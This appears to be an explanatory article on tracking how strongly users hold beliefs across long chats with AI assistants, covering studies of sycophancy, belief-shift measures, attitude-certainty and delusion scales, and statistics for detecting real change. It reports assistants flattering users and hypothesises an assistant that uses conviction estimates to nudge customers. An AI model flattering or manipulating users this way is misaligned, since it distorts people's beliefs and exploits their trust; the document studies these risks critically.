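# Tracking how strongly users hold their beliefs over long conversations with AI assistants

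## What a conviction tracker would measure, and who would use it

People ask AI assistants about their health, work, politics and families, and some use the same assistant for months. Their beliefs may strengthen or weaken in that time. A conviction tracker is any procedure that estimates how strongly a person holds a belief and updates the estimate as the conversation goes on. It could be as simple as a slider that appears every ten minutes, or a second language model that scores each message the person writes.

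A user who believes that a supplement cured her migraines might open a conversation with "I think it was the supplement" and rate the strength of her belief at 60 out of 100 on a slider. Forty turns later, without having seen the slider again, she might write "the supplement is what stopped them." She sounds surer, but a tracker has to measure whether she is and, if so, identify what made her surer.

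### Turns, sessions and memory

A turn is one message from either side, so forty turns are twenty messages from her and twenty replies. That is a long conversation by the standard of public chat logs. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two turns, a single question and its answer, in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real conversations. Some conversations are much longer, including some of the most worrying ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from only 19 users, all of whom had reported psychological harm from a chatbot.

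A session is one conversation without a break. Within a session, the assistant works from its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation from the company behind the Claude models, defines this as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. The largest windows on Anthropic's list hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so forty turns of ordinary chat fit easily. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls context rot. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may summarize the early part or drop the oldest text. Either step can lose the 60. For example, a summary might read "user credits a supplement for her migraine relief" and omit how strongly she believes it.

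Assistant memory is what the software carries from one session into the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has grown in stages. From April 2024, the assistant could save notes, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember this". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without a request. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a trip the user has taken. OpenAI presents memory as a way to learn preferences, projects and constraints. OpenAI doesn't list strength of belief, but a system that can store "takes a supplement for migraines" could also store a number for how strongly the user believes it works. The user might not find out, because the summary she can read and correct does not necessarily include every detail that memory can reference, according to OpenAI's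 help page.

### Stance can stay put while conviction moves

Measuring how strongly someone holds a belief requires first identifying what the belief is. This is difficult because people can change their claims during a conversation. A user might say "the supplement cured my migraines" and, within an hour, "the supplement helps with my headaches." If she sounds surer the second time, it may only be because the second claim is easier to defend. A tracker that compares her tone across the two messages would report a change in one belief when she had stated two different ones.

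With the content fixed, two things can still change. Her stance is the side she takes: for the claim, against it, or neutral. Her conviction is how strongly she holds to that side. (Strength itself comes in several kinds, such as the probability she gives the claim and how sure she is that her own view is right, but a single number will do for now.) Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, turned this distinction into arithmetic. Their 304 participants rated claims on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated response, and rated the claims again. The slider could not rest at 50, so everyone had to take a side. Subtracting 50 from each rating gives a number *x* whose sign is the stance and whose size, |*x*|, is the strength. A *belief switch* happens when the sign changes. The *belief shift* is

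*a* · (*x*<sub>after</sub> − *x*<sub>before</sub>),

where *a* is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift means that the person moved toward the AI's side.

The migraine user's 60 becomes +10. If the assistant backs the supplement and she ends at 85, or +35, there is no switch and the shift is 25. If the assistant casts doubt instead and she ends at 40, or −10, there is a switch and the shift is 20, but her conviction is unchanged because she holds the opposite view as weakly as she held the first. A record of stances alone would show only the second change, even though she moved less.

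Misses like that would be common. In the experiment, 28.7% of responses showed what Wu and colleagues call reinforcement, in which the AI agreed with the person and the person then held the same view more strongly. Another 9.0% showed weakening, in which the person kept a view opposed to the AI's but held it less firmly. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of responses, didn't change in 22.1%, and moved against what the AI had said in 19.3%. Some of that last group had misread the AI's stance. When the researchers went by the stance participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%. So a tracker also needs to record what the user thought the assistant was saying, which the transcript may not show.

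### Why she might sound surer

The innocent explanation for a rise in her conviction is new evidence. Over forty turns, the assistant may have described a clinical trial, or she may have gone back to her diary and counted the weeks without an attack. If the evidence is good, her conviction ought to rise, so a tracker that flagged every rise as a problem would wrongly flag learning.

The first explanation people give is that the assistant agreed with the user. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. Researchers test for it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists four from earlier work: agreeing with false statements, endorsing what the user did in a quarrel, supporting the user's politics, and failing to question how the user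 has framed a problem. Sycophancy also varies in degree. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) sorts replies into five levels by how far they validate the user's perspective. An assistant that told the migraine user "you clearly know your own body" would be sycophantic without saying anything false.

The flattery may not be what made her surer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in tasks that ranged from investing to sharing money with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked the decision over with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favored the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chat than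 without it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The narrower gap was in choices rather than beliefs, but the participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, and more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Because the agreeable replies also carried information, the first two explanations are hard to separate. Evidence and encouragement can arrive in the same message.

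Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar result over a longer period. In their three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of a sycophantic assistant felt no more certain of their perspectives than users of a neutral one, though they felt more certain than users of an assistant designed to challenge them. The same researchers cite earlier work in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, so the effect can happen, but a tracker can't be designed on the assumption that it will.

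A third possibility is that only her tone has changed. People pick up the vocabulary of whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat as the increase in a speaker's chance of using a noun when the other side has just used it. For users replying to ChatGPT, the average increase was 14 percentage points, compared with 10 to 13 in two collections of conversations between people. ChatGPT's own increase was 44 points. So if an assistant writes "this is what stopped your migraines", she may repeat the phrase without having changed her mind, and the assistant may have picked it up from her in the first place. This evidence is indirect, because Blevins counted nouns and function words in conversations with older models, not expressions of certainty. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports only limited borrowing in short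 navigation tasks, confined to particular features of language. Still, if the assistant has been making flat assertions for twenty messages, her shift from "I think" to a flat assertion is weak evidence that she has become more certain.

An apparent change can also come from measurement error, when neither her belief nor her manner has changed. Words indicate the strength of a belief only roughly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Her slider rating of 60 is also imprecise, since she might have picked 70 if asked an hour later.

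### From a message to a decision

Any conviction tracker has to estimate how strongly a user holds a belief, either from the user's answers to questions or by inference, then record that estimate, update it, and act on it. An error at any step carries over to the next.

A tracker can ask her to move the slider again, which gives an elicited measure, or it can infer an estimate from what she has written. Inference takes less effort and does not interrupt her, but it has much less information to work from. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label users' next messages in WildChat and a second collection, ShareChat. Where users were replying to something checkable, 28.7% of the messages questioned or disputed it. The rest count as "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without a visible objection. If the migraine user ignores a caveat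 about placebo effects and asks about dosage, she counts as accepting the caveat, though she may not believe it.

Jin and colleagues directly observed the gap between what people write and what they think by having 1,058 users annotate their own messages with private thoughts as they chatted. In one conversation, the user found a travel checklist generic and was annoyed that it ignored the conference the trip was for, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied belief change by collecting ratings from 1,035 people before and after a chat of five to ten exchanges, then having language models predict each person's shift. Predictions and actual shifts correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Even a correlation of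 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people, and some models' predictions were consistently too high or too low.

Choices about how to record conviction are hard to undo. A score of 85 is nearly useless a month later without the exact claim, the date, whether the user gave the number or a model guessed it, and how far off the guess might be.

Updating the estimate means deciding how much the latest message should change it. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) shows one way to do this in a support chatbot that estimates what the user needs. The chatbot keeps several guesses, written in plain language. After each reply from the user, it computes how probable that reply would be if each guess were true, then converts the scores into a probability for each guess. A conviction tracker could use the same method to keep a probability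 for both "she is barely persuaded" and "she is nearly certain", which would reflect uncertainty better than raising a single estimate from 60 to 85 because of one sentence.

What counts as acting depends on who wants the number.

### Three users with different needs

A researcher studying what changes people's minds can ask participants to rate their beliefs during an experiment. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a claim from 0 to 100 before a dialogue with a persuasive language model, after each of its messages, and again at the end. About half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs considerably early on, then partly reversed the change, a pattern that ratings taken only before and after the dialogue would have hidden. The researchers acknowledge that repeated questions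 may themselves change the answers. Errors in individual ratings, such as a 60 that should have been a 70, matter little in this kind of study if they are random and the sample is large.

A developer auditing many conversations usually cannot question the users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking among other things for exchanges that could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They mainly counted the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to think or do. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single transcripts, so a belief that hardened over ten sessions would have looked like ten separate conversations. A developer running this kind of audit needs a reliable rate that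 can be compared across models, but doesn't need to know exactly how strongly any one user holds a belief.

An assistant that adjusts its replies during a conversation needs an accurate estimate of how strongly the individual user holds a belief. If a user is nearly certain and mentions that she has stopped taking her prescribed medication, she should get a different reply than if she is idly wondering. Errors can't average out across a large sample, and a bad estimate affects the user directly. Each adjusted reply may also shift the belief that the assistant estimates next. This is the most demanding use of a conviction tracker, and the one with the weakest evidence that inference from text is good enough.

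Whether assistants should estimate users' conviction remains a question even if they can do it accurately. Greater accuracy may make the question more pressing because, as Moore and colleagues point out, detailed measurement of persuasion can be used to manipulate people as well as to study persuasion. From a reading of 60, a careful assistant might conclude that the user is probably open to hearing about placebo effects, while one run by a supplement company might conclude that the customer needs a little more reassurance. The participants in the persuasion experiment had agreed to have their beliefs measured, but the migraine user came for advice, and estimating her conviction without her knowledge raises privacy objections even if the estimate never leaves the server. An inaccurate tracker can also do harm. If it puts her at 85 when she is still at 60, the assistant may lecture her about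 a certainty she does not have.

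## Scales for measuring how strongly a belief is held

When the migraine user moves a slider to 60, she could be reporting how much she agrees with the claim, how sure she is of it, or how much she cares whether it is true. Psychologists have separate scales for each, most of which they built to study attitudes. *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines these as general evaluations of a person, object or issue. Her liking for the supplement is an attitude, but her claim that it stopped her migraines is a belief about cause and effect, so findings about attitudes may not fully apply to it.

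Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave the standard definition of a strong attitude in 1995 as one that is durable and has an impact. A durable attitude persists over time and resists persuasion. An attitude with impact guides behavior and biases how the person takes in new information. Nobody can observe durability during a conversation, so researchers ask about features that tend to go with it, such as certainty and importance. Tormala and Rucker treat these features as predictors of strength, distinct from strength itself. On that view, a conviction score is a prediction of how well the belief will last, and it can be wrong even if the user answers honestly.

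Researchers long disagreed about whether the features of a strongly held belief reflect one underlying quantity. In his 1988 article *Conviction*, Robert Abelson asked people, for example, whether they could imagine changing their minds, how often they thought about an issue and how easily they could explain their views. The answers fell into three clusters, which he called emotional commitment, ego preoccupation and cognitive elaboration. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) review the later dispute and conclude that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several things.

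Combining different aspects of belief strength into one score can hide the differences that matter most for tracking. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) separated commitment to a position from embeddedness, which is how closely the attitude is linked to a person's self-concept, values and knowledge. More committed people judged evidence more selectively and became more polarized, while people with more embedded attitudes sought out more information. If a tracker averaged the two measures, a user who would dismiss a link to a clinical trial could get the same score as one who would open it.

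### Extremity, importance and speed

Extremity is how far an answer lies from the neutral point of the scale. Wu and colleagues' |*x*|, the distance of a slider rating from 50, measures extremity. Measuring it requires no extra question, and more extreme views usually change less when challenged. In a 1996 study that Tormala and Rucker describe, John Bassili asked people about employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised counterpoints to their views. People with more extreme initial views adjusted them less.

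An extreme rating doesn't always mean that a belief is strongly held, and some exceptions could easily arise with a chatbot. In the 1960s, William McGuire found that people would strongly endorse a truism, such as the value of brushing one's teeth daily, but give way under argument because they had never had to defend it. A user who sets the slider to 95 after hearing only encouragement may be in the same position. Extremity also has little to do with how much people know. According to Tormala and Rucker, people's views can become more extreme when they just have time to think about an issue, or when they discuss it with others who already agree.

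A neutral answer at the middle of a scale may come from someone who doesn't care or from someone with strong reasons on both sides. To tell these apart, researchers ask about favorable and unfavorable reactions on separate scales.

Importance is how much a person cares about an issue. In one experiment, participants imagined being in a car accident or on a vacation that went badly, drew the scene, and rated how important traffic safety was to them. Those who had imagined the accident gave higher ratings. Important attitudes last longer, resist attack better and predict behavior better, and people process information about them more deeply. But importance is a poor guide to what someone thinks is true. A woman who lost her job because of migraines might care a great deal about a migraine supplement and have no idea whether it works.

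A third component, accessibility, is how quickly an attitude comes to mind. Researchers measure it by timing answers. In a 1982 experiment, Russell Fazio and colleagues had some participants report their attitudes toward a set of puzzles once, while others reported them and then copied their answers onto two more forms. The second group later answered faster. Attitudes that come to mind quickly tend to be harder to change, longer lasting and more predictive of behavior. Koriat and Adiv (2011) use response time together with certainty to separate the stable part of a person's judgments from the part that varies. They hold that people construct such judgments on the spot from whatever associations come to mind, so some fluctuation is normal even when nobody has tried to persuade them. A chatbot could log the delay before each message, but that delay also includes time spent reading the last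 reply, typing and possibly doing unrelated things.

### Moral conviction

People hold some views strongly because they see them as matters of right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, measure this by asking people, typically with items such as how much their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The researchers don't decide in advance which topics are moral, because people differ on this. For example, two people may both dislike eating meat, one because they think meat production is immoral and the other because of the taste (Luttrell and Togans, 2021).

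Across 21 issues in three studies, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as true everywhere. People also rely less on authorities when their moral convictions are at stake. After accounting for certainty and importance, Luttrell and Togans still found that moralized attitudes were more stable over time, though the size of the effect depended on the topic. Skitka and colleagues advise against using importance or certainty as a substitute for moral conviction, because these measures sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction.

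A high score on the moral scale doesn't predict resistance to every argument. In an experiment on recycling that Tormala and Rucker describe, people whose attitudes had a moral basis were more persuaded by a moral argument against recycling than by a practical one. The migraine user's claim about her supplement might score near the bottom of the scale. If she came to believe that drug companies were hiding natural cures, that belief could score near the top, and it could take quite different arguments to change her mind.

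### Two people who both answer 80

*Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) divides certainty into clarity and correctness. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's own attitude is. Correctness is the sense that the attitude is right, which is what people usually mean by "certainty" when they talk about being sure. On the paper's nine-point scales, people rate, for example, how certain they are that they know their true attitude (clarity) and how certain they are that it is the correct one to have (correctness).

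Suppose the migraine user and her brother both answer 80 out of 100 when asked how strongly they agree that the supplement stopped her migraines. She rates her clarity at 9 and her correctness at 8. He rates his clarity at 8 but his correctness at 3, because he knows which way he leans but is relying only on her account. They have the same stance and the same extremity, 30 points from neutral, but he would probably change his mind sooner.

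The numbers for the two siblings are invented, but real people with similar attitudes can differ in certainty in this way. In *Values and attitude certainty*, Blankenship and colleagues (2022) had 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies and write down their thoughts. A computer then gave some of the students made-up feedback that their thoughts rested either weakly or strongly on their values. Attitudes afterward averaged 5.85 in the "weak" group and 5.64 in the "strong" group on nine-point scales, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clarity averaged 5.57 in the "weak" group and 6.36 in the "strong" group, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation that did not appear in the attitude scores. Correctness did not differ reliably.

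Agreement scores also can't be used directly as a measure of how strongly people feel. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had 112 students rate their agreement with statements on political and social issues, and separately how strongly they felt. On four of the seven issues selected for the experiment, the correlation between the two ratings was between −0.11 and 0. These low correlations don't prove that students with extreme views had weak feelings, since strong feelings at both ends of the agreement scale would cancel out.

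Clarity and correctness are also affected by different things. People become clearer about a view when they repeat it or talk to a good listener, and surer that it is correct when they learn that others share it. In a long chat, the migraine user can restate her claim to an assistant that responds patiently and then perhaps agrees. If an assistant's agreement works like agreement from other people, only that agreement should make her much surer that she is right. Restating the claim and being listened to might help her say what she thinks without making it seem any truer.

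A failed attempt to change someone's mind can make them more certain of their belief. In a 2002 experiment by Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty, people argued against a message that they believed was either strong or weak, though everyone had read the same arguments. Both groups kept their attitudes, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain. An assistant might therefore challenge the supplement claim, see the slider stay at 80 and conclude that nothing had changed, even though the user had become harder to persuade.

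People also infer how certain they are from how much thinking they believe they have done. In another experiment in the chapter by Tormala and Rucker, participants became more certain after being told that they had listed more thoughts than most people. Discussing a supplement for two hours might have a similar effect, whatever the quality of the discussion.

High certainty usually makes an attitude more resistant to persuasion and a better predictor of behavior. But *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments in which certainty strengthened one-sided attitudes and weakened ambivalent ones. A tracker that treats every rise in certainty as a rise in conviction would record ambivalent attitudes as getting stronger when they were getting weaker.

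### Why an agreement score is not a credence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. An agreement score of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 isn't necessarily a credence of 80%, because people may use the scale to express other things. Someone who is 99% sure that a supplement helps a little might rate their agreement with "the supplement helps" at only 60, because they think the benefit is small.

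The midpoints also differ in meaning. A credence of 50% means that the person thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. In the *Generalized Belief Measure*, a questionnaire that works for any statement, people rate the statement on five seven-point scales such as true–false and right–wrong. According to the instructions, a 4 means that the person is undecided or doesn't understand the adjective pair, so it can't be converted to a probability.

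Credences should also follow the rules of probability, which don't apply to agreement scores. If the migraine user gives a claim 80%, she should give its denial 20%. If her credences are well calibrated, about four in five of the many claims she gives 80% should turn out true. A set of agreement scores can't be checked this way. People can strongly agree with the questionnaire's example, "Federal Taxes Should be Reduced", even though no future event will settle it.

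### Scoring a credence

A researcher can ask for a credence directly: "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that this is true?" People may shade their answers, though, to seem decisive or modest. In 1950, Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way of scoring forecasts that removes the reward for shading. In the simplest version, a person who reports a probability *r* receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not.

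Say that the migraine user privately thinks there is a 70% chance that she will have fewer than three attacks next month. If she reports 70%, her penalty will be 0.09 if she is right and 0.49 if she is wrong, so she can expect

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she exaggerates to 90%, the possible penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected penalty rises to 0.25. If she retreats to 50%, it is also 0.25. For any private credence *q*, the expected penalty is

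*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *r* = *q*, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. This result depends on the squaring. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming 100%, so she would do best to fake certainty.

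The incentive to report a belief accurately is weak close to the truth. If a user is 70% confident but reports 80%, her expected penalty rises by only 0.01, or one cent if a perfect score is worth a dollar. The argument that scoring encourages accurate reports also assumes that she cares only about her score, but someone chatting about her health may care more about sounding sensible.

A larger difficulty is that the formula requires a known outcome. The user can count next month's attacks, but nobody can observe how many she would have had without the supplement, so the formula can't be applied to "The supplement stopped my migraines." Claims about values have the same problem, as do many delusional beliefs, such as being chosen for a secret mission. Substituting a checkable claim, such as a prediction of next month's attacks, helps only partly, since she might expect few attacks just because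 she will be on vacation.

Some payment schemes work without a known outcome. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. But it needs many people to answer the same question, and the question of why one user's migraines stopped is about her alone. An assistant can ask her for a credence but can't score it.

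### Reliability and validity

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results when the thing it measures has not changed. Researchers can give the same people the scale twice (test–retest reliability) or have two raters score the same person (inter-rater reliability). They can also check whether the items on the scale go together, which is internal consistency. The usual statistic for that is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. For *k* items with an average correlation of *c*, its standardized form is

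α = *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

The five-item *Generalized Belief Measure* should have an alpha above 0.90. An alpha of 0.90 requires an average correlation between items of about 0.64, which, on the usual assumptions, is also the reliability of a single item. So if an assistant asked only one of the five questions to avoid bothering the user, random error would make up about 36% of the variation between people's scores, compared with 10% for the full scale.

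A scale is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. If a person always answers 80 to look consistent, her answers are perfectly reliable but may have nothing to do with her belief. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* shows how to build a case for validity. The researchers developed an 11-item scale of how stable people think their own attitudes are. They tested its consistency over five weeks, then compared it with scales for related traits to check that it overlapped where it should and differed where it should. Then they tested whether the scores predicted how stable people's attitudes on several topics actually were. A conviction tracker needs similar evidence that today's score predicts what happens to the belief later. Test–retest figures are harder to interpret for conviction, because a different answer may reflect a change of mind rather than an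 unreliable scale.

### How clinicians grade delusional conviction

Psychiatrists and psychologists also measure how firmly patients hold delusional beliefs and whether treatment is loosening them. Jane Eisen and colleagues published the Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale in 1998. A clinician interviews the patient about a belief, for example that she is hideously ugly, and scores seven items from 0 to 4. One item is conviction, and others include how the patient explains why people disagree with her and whether she ever tries to disprove the belief. Six of the items add up to a total out of 24, and a belief counts as delusional if the total is at least 18 and the conviction score is 4.

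Gillian Haddock and colleagues published the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS) in 1999. Its six items on delusions rate conviction separately from preoccupation, distress and disruption to the patient's life. In the same year, Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues introduced the Peters Delusions Inventory for the general population. Respondents say whether they have had unusual beliefs or experiences, such as feeling that people drop hints about them, and rate their distress, preoccupation and conviction for each "yes". The original had 40 questions, and a 2004 version has 21.

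| Scale | Who rates | Anchors for conviction | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale | Clinician, after an interview | 0: completely convinced the belief is false; 2: it may or may not be true; 4: completely convinced it is true | For the total score, 0.96 between raters and 0.95 on retest; alpha 0.87 |
| PSYRATS, delusions | Clinician or trained interviewer | 0: none; 1: under 10%; 2: 10–49%; 3: 50–99%; 4: 100% | Excellent agreement between raters |
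| Peters Delusions Inventory, 21 items | The respondent | 1: does not believe it is true; 5: believes it is absolutely true | Alpha 0.82 |

The Brown scale's high reliability figures are for its total score, so a tracker that used only the conviction item might not be as reliable. PSYRATS is also too coarse to track small changes. A patient who goes from 55% sure to 95% sure still scores 3, even though most persuasion experiments produce far smaller changes. The scale is better at separating near-certainty from total certainty, which matters more in treating a delusion.

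Peters and colleagues' results also support measuring conviction separately from the content of a belief. On average, one in four healthy adults endorsed any given item, and the total scores of healthy people and psychotic inpatients overlapped considerably. Distress, preoccupation and conviction distinguished the two groups. An assistant that flagged users for unusual beliefs alone would therefore flag many healthy people.

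### What could work inside a chat

A language model could ask users the questions from the Brown scale or PSYRATS, but the published reliability figures come from trained clinicians who probed the answers and chose the ratings themselves. A new study would have to compare the model's ratings with clinicians' ratings. The Peters inventory needs no clinician, but its twenty-one questions cover a range of unusual beliefs, such as hidden messages, and would be out of place in a conversation about migraines. An assistant could use the inventory's five-point conviction rating for a single claim, though the alpha of 0.82 would not apply to that rating alone.

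Short, direct scales are the most promising for a chat. For a factual claim, an assistant could ask for a credence and then for a correctness rating, which measure different things. Someone with a year-long headache diary and someone with a hunch might both say 80%, but a single bad week would probably change the second person's credence more. A credence makes little sense for a claim about values, so the assistant could replace it with the moral conviction item. An importance item is worth adding if the assistant needs to know how much the subject matters to the user.

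An assistant should store these answers separately, with the wording of each question, because the research gives no formula for combining them. It should also ask sparingly, since repeatedly stating a view can make it clearer and more extreme.

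## Telling a real change from noise when people are asked repeatedly

Suppose the migraine user rates her belief at 60 before a long chat about the supplement and at 85 afterward. She may have become more convinced, but slider ratings also vary by chance, so she might have given two different numbers even without the chat. Before a tracker records a change, its designers need to know how far apart two ratings can be when the belief has stayed the same.

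### How far one person has to move

Clinical psychologists have the same problem when a patient scores better after therapy. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, recommend a *reliable change index*, which divides a person's change by the typical size of the change that measurement error alone would produce:

RC = (*x*<sub>after</sub> − *x*<sub>before</sub>) / *S*<sub>diff</sub>, where *S*<sub>diff</sub> = √2 · *s* · √(1 − *r*).

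Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *r* is the reliability of the scale. The term *s*√(1 − *r*) is the typical error in one rating, and the √2 accounts for error in both ratings. If RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time.

For a slider from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in one rating is 25 × √0.2 = 11.2 points. *S*<sub>diff</sub> is then 15.8 points, and the threshold is 1.96 × 15.8 = 31 points. The migraine user moved 25 points, which is below the threshold and gives an RC of 1.58. About one person in nine would move at least that far in either direction without any change of belief.

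A difference of less than 31 points doesn't show that her belief stayed the same. If it had really risen by 25 points, the two ratings would have only about a 35% chance of differing by 31 or more. And because the slider ends at 100, a user who starts above 69 can never reach the threshold by becoming more convinced, so the index is least useful for detecting increases in certainty among people who are already nearly certain.

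A reliable change may also be too small to matter. Jacobson and Truax describe an imaginary patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where patients average 40 and healthy people 60. The reliable change index (RC) is 3.16, so the patient has almost certainly improved, but the score is still below 50, halfway between the two averages. They would call this patient improved but not recovered.

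The 5% error rate applies to a single comparison. Suppose an assistant asks for a rating after each of its twenty replies and compares every answer with the first. If the rating errors are independent, a user whose belief never changes has about a 40% chance of crossing the 31-point threshold at least once. A tracker that checks this often needs a higher threshold, which makes real changes even harder to detect.

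### Why averages can detect smaller changes

Random errors partly cancel when a researcher averages over many people. The error in the average change shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the threshold for 100 people is a tenth of the threshold for one. This table assumes a standard deviation of 25 and no source of variation except measurement error:

| Reliability of the slider | One person must move | The average of 100 people must move |
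|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 41.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.80 | 31.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.90 | 21.9 points | 2.2 points |

In practice, a group's average needs to move somewhat further than this, because people also differ in how much they really change. If those real differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 3.1 in the middle row becomes 4.3, which is still far less than 31. Researchers can therefore establish that a chatbot moves its users by five points on average without being able to identify any individual user who moved.

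A study also needs fewer people if it asks the same people twice. According to *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025), an experiment that asks only after the treatment needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (five points on this slider). One that also asks beforehand needs 200 to 600, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

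Averaging does nothing about errors that push everyone in the same direction, and repeated questioning can produce several of these.

### Extreme answers tend to become less extreme

Someone who gives a very high rating probably holds a strong belief, but the error in that particular rating was probably upward too. The next error is as likely to be downward as upward, so the second rating will usually be lower. This is regression to the mean. Jacobson and Truax use a standard formula for estimating a person's true score from an observed score *X*:

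*T* = *rX* + (1 − *r*)*M*,

where *M* is the average for the group. With a reliability of 0.8 and a group average of 50, a user who answers 95 has an estimated true score of 86. If someone asks her again, the best prediction is 86, a drop of nine points that no conversation caused. For the migraine user's 60, the expected drop is only two points.

If an assistant started measuring conviction only when a user sounded unusually sure, the next ratings would be lower on average whatever the assistant said. Its developer might conclude from the drop that the assistant's gentle corrections were working.

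Regression to the mean can also look like persuasion in an experiment. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the persuasive language model supported the claim if the participant's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise. It therefore always pushed people toward the other end of the scale, which is also the direction in which extreme ratings drift. If first ratings averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and the reliability was 0.8, participants would appear to move four points toward the persuader on average, even without a conversation. A control group that answers the same questions but talks about something else corrects for this, since its ratings will drift too.

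### When the question changes the answer

Asking people for a rating can affect their next one. The question may get them thinking about the subject, which psychologists call priming. They may also repeat an earlier answer to look consistent, or give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. Therapists see a similar effect when patients do better on a test because they have taken it before. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review of the method, covers several debates, including how to allow for such practice effects.

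For years, many political scientists avoided asking about an opinion both before and after an experimental treatment because they feared these effects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with asking only after the treatment in six experiments and found no significant difference in the average results. Many researchers concluded that they could ask twice.

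Jordan and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six short experiments. Two of these, chosen at random, measured the person's opinion once, and the other four measured it twice. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. On one panel, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among people who were asked only afterward, but by 6.8 points among those who had already given an opinion.

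Effects were smaller with repeated questions in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though only five of those differences were statistically significant on their own. The one large exception was an experiment about the location of an opioid clinic, where the effect on one panel was 77% larger with repeated questions. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a small bias. The abstract of a later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reaches the same conclusion.

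People's tendency to stay close to a view they have already stated would explain why the effects shrank. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call this the "opinion anchor" hypothesis. If it holds, a user who has already given a conviction tracker an answer of 60 will report less change than she has undergone. The survey evidence comes from people who answered twice, so the tendency could be stronger or weaker in someone who has answered twenty times.

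When each person goes through two treatments in turn, the second rating may still reflect the first conversation. Suppose half of a group talks first to an assistant that supports the supplement and then to one that questions it, while the other half does the reverse. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that if the true effect is *τ* and the average carryover differs between the two orders by *δ*, pooling both ratings gives *τ* + *δ*/2. If carryover is the same in both orders, *δ* is zero and the result is not distorted.

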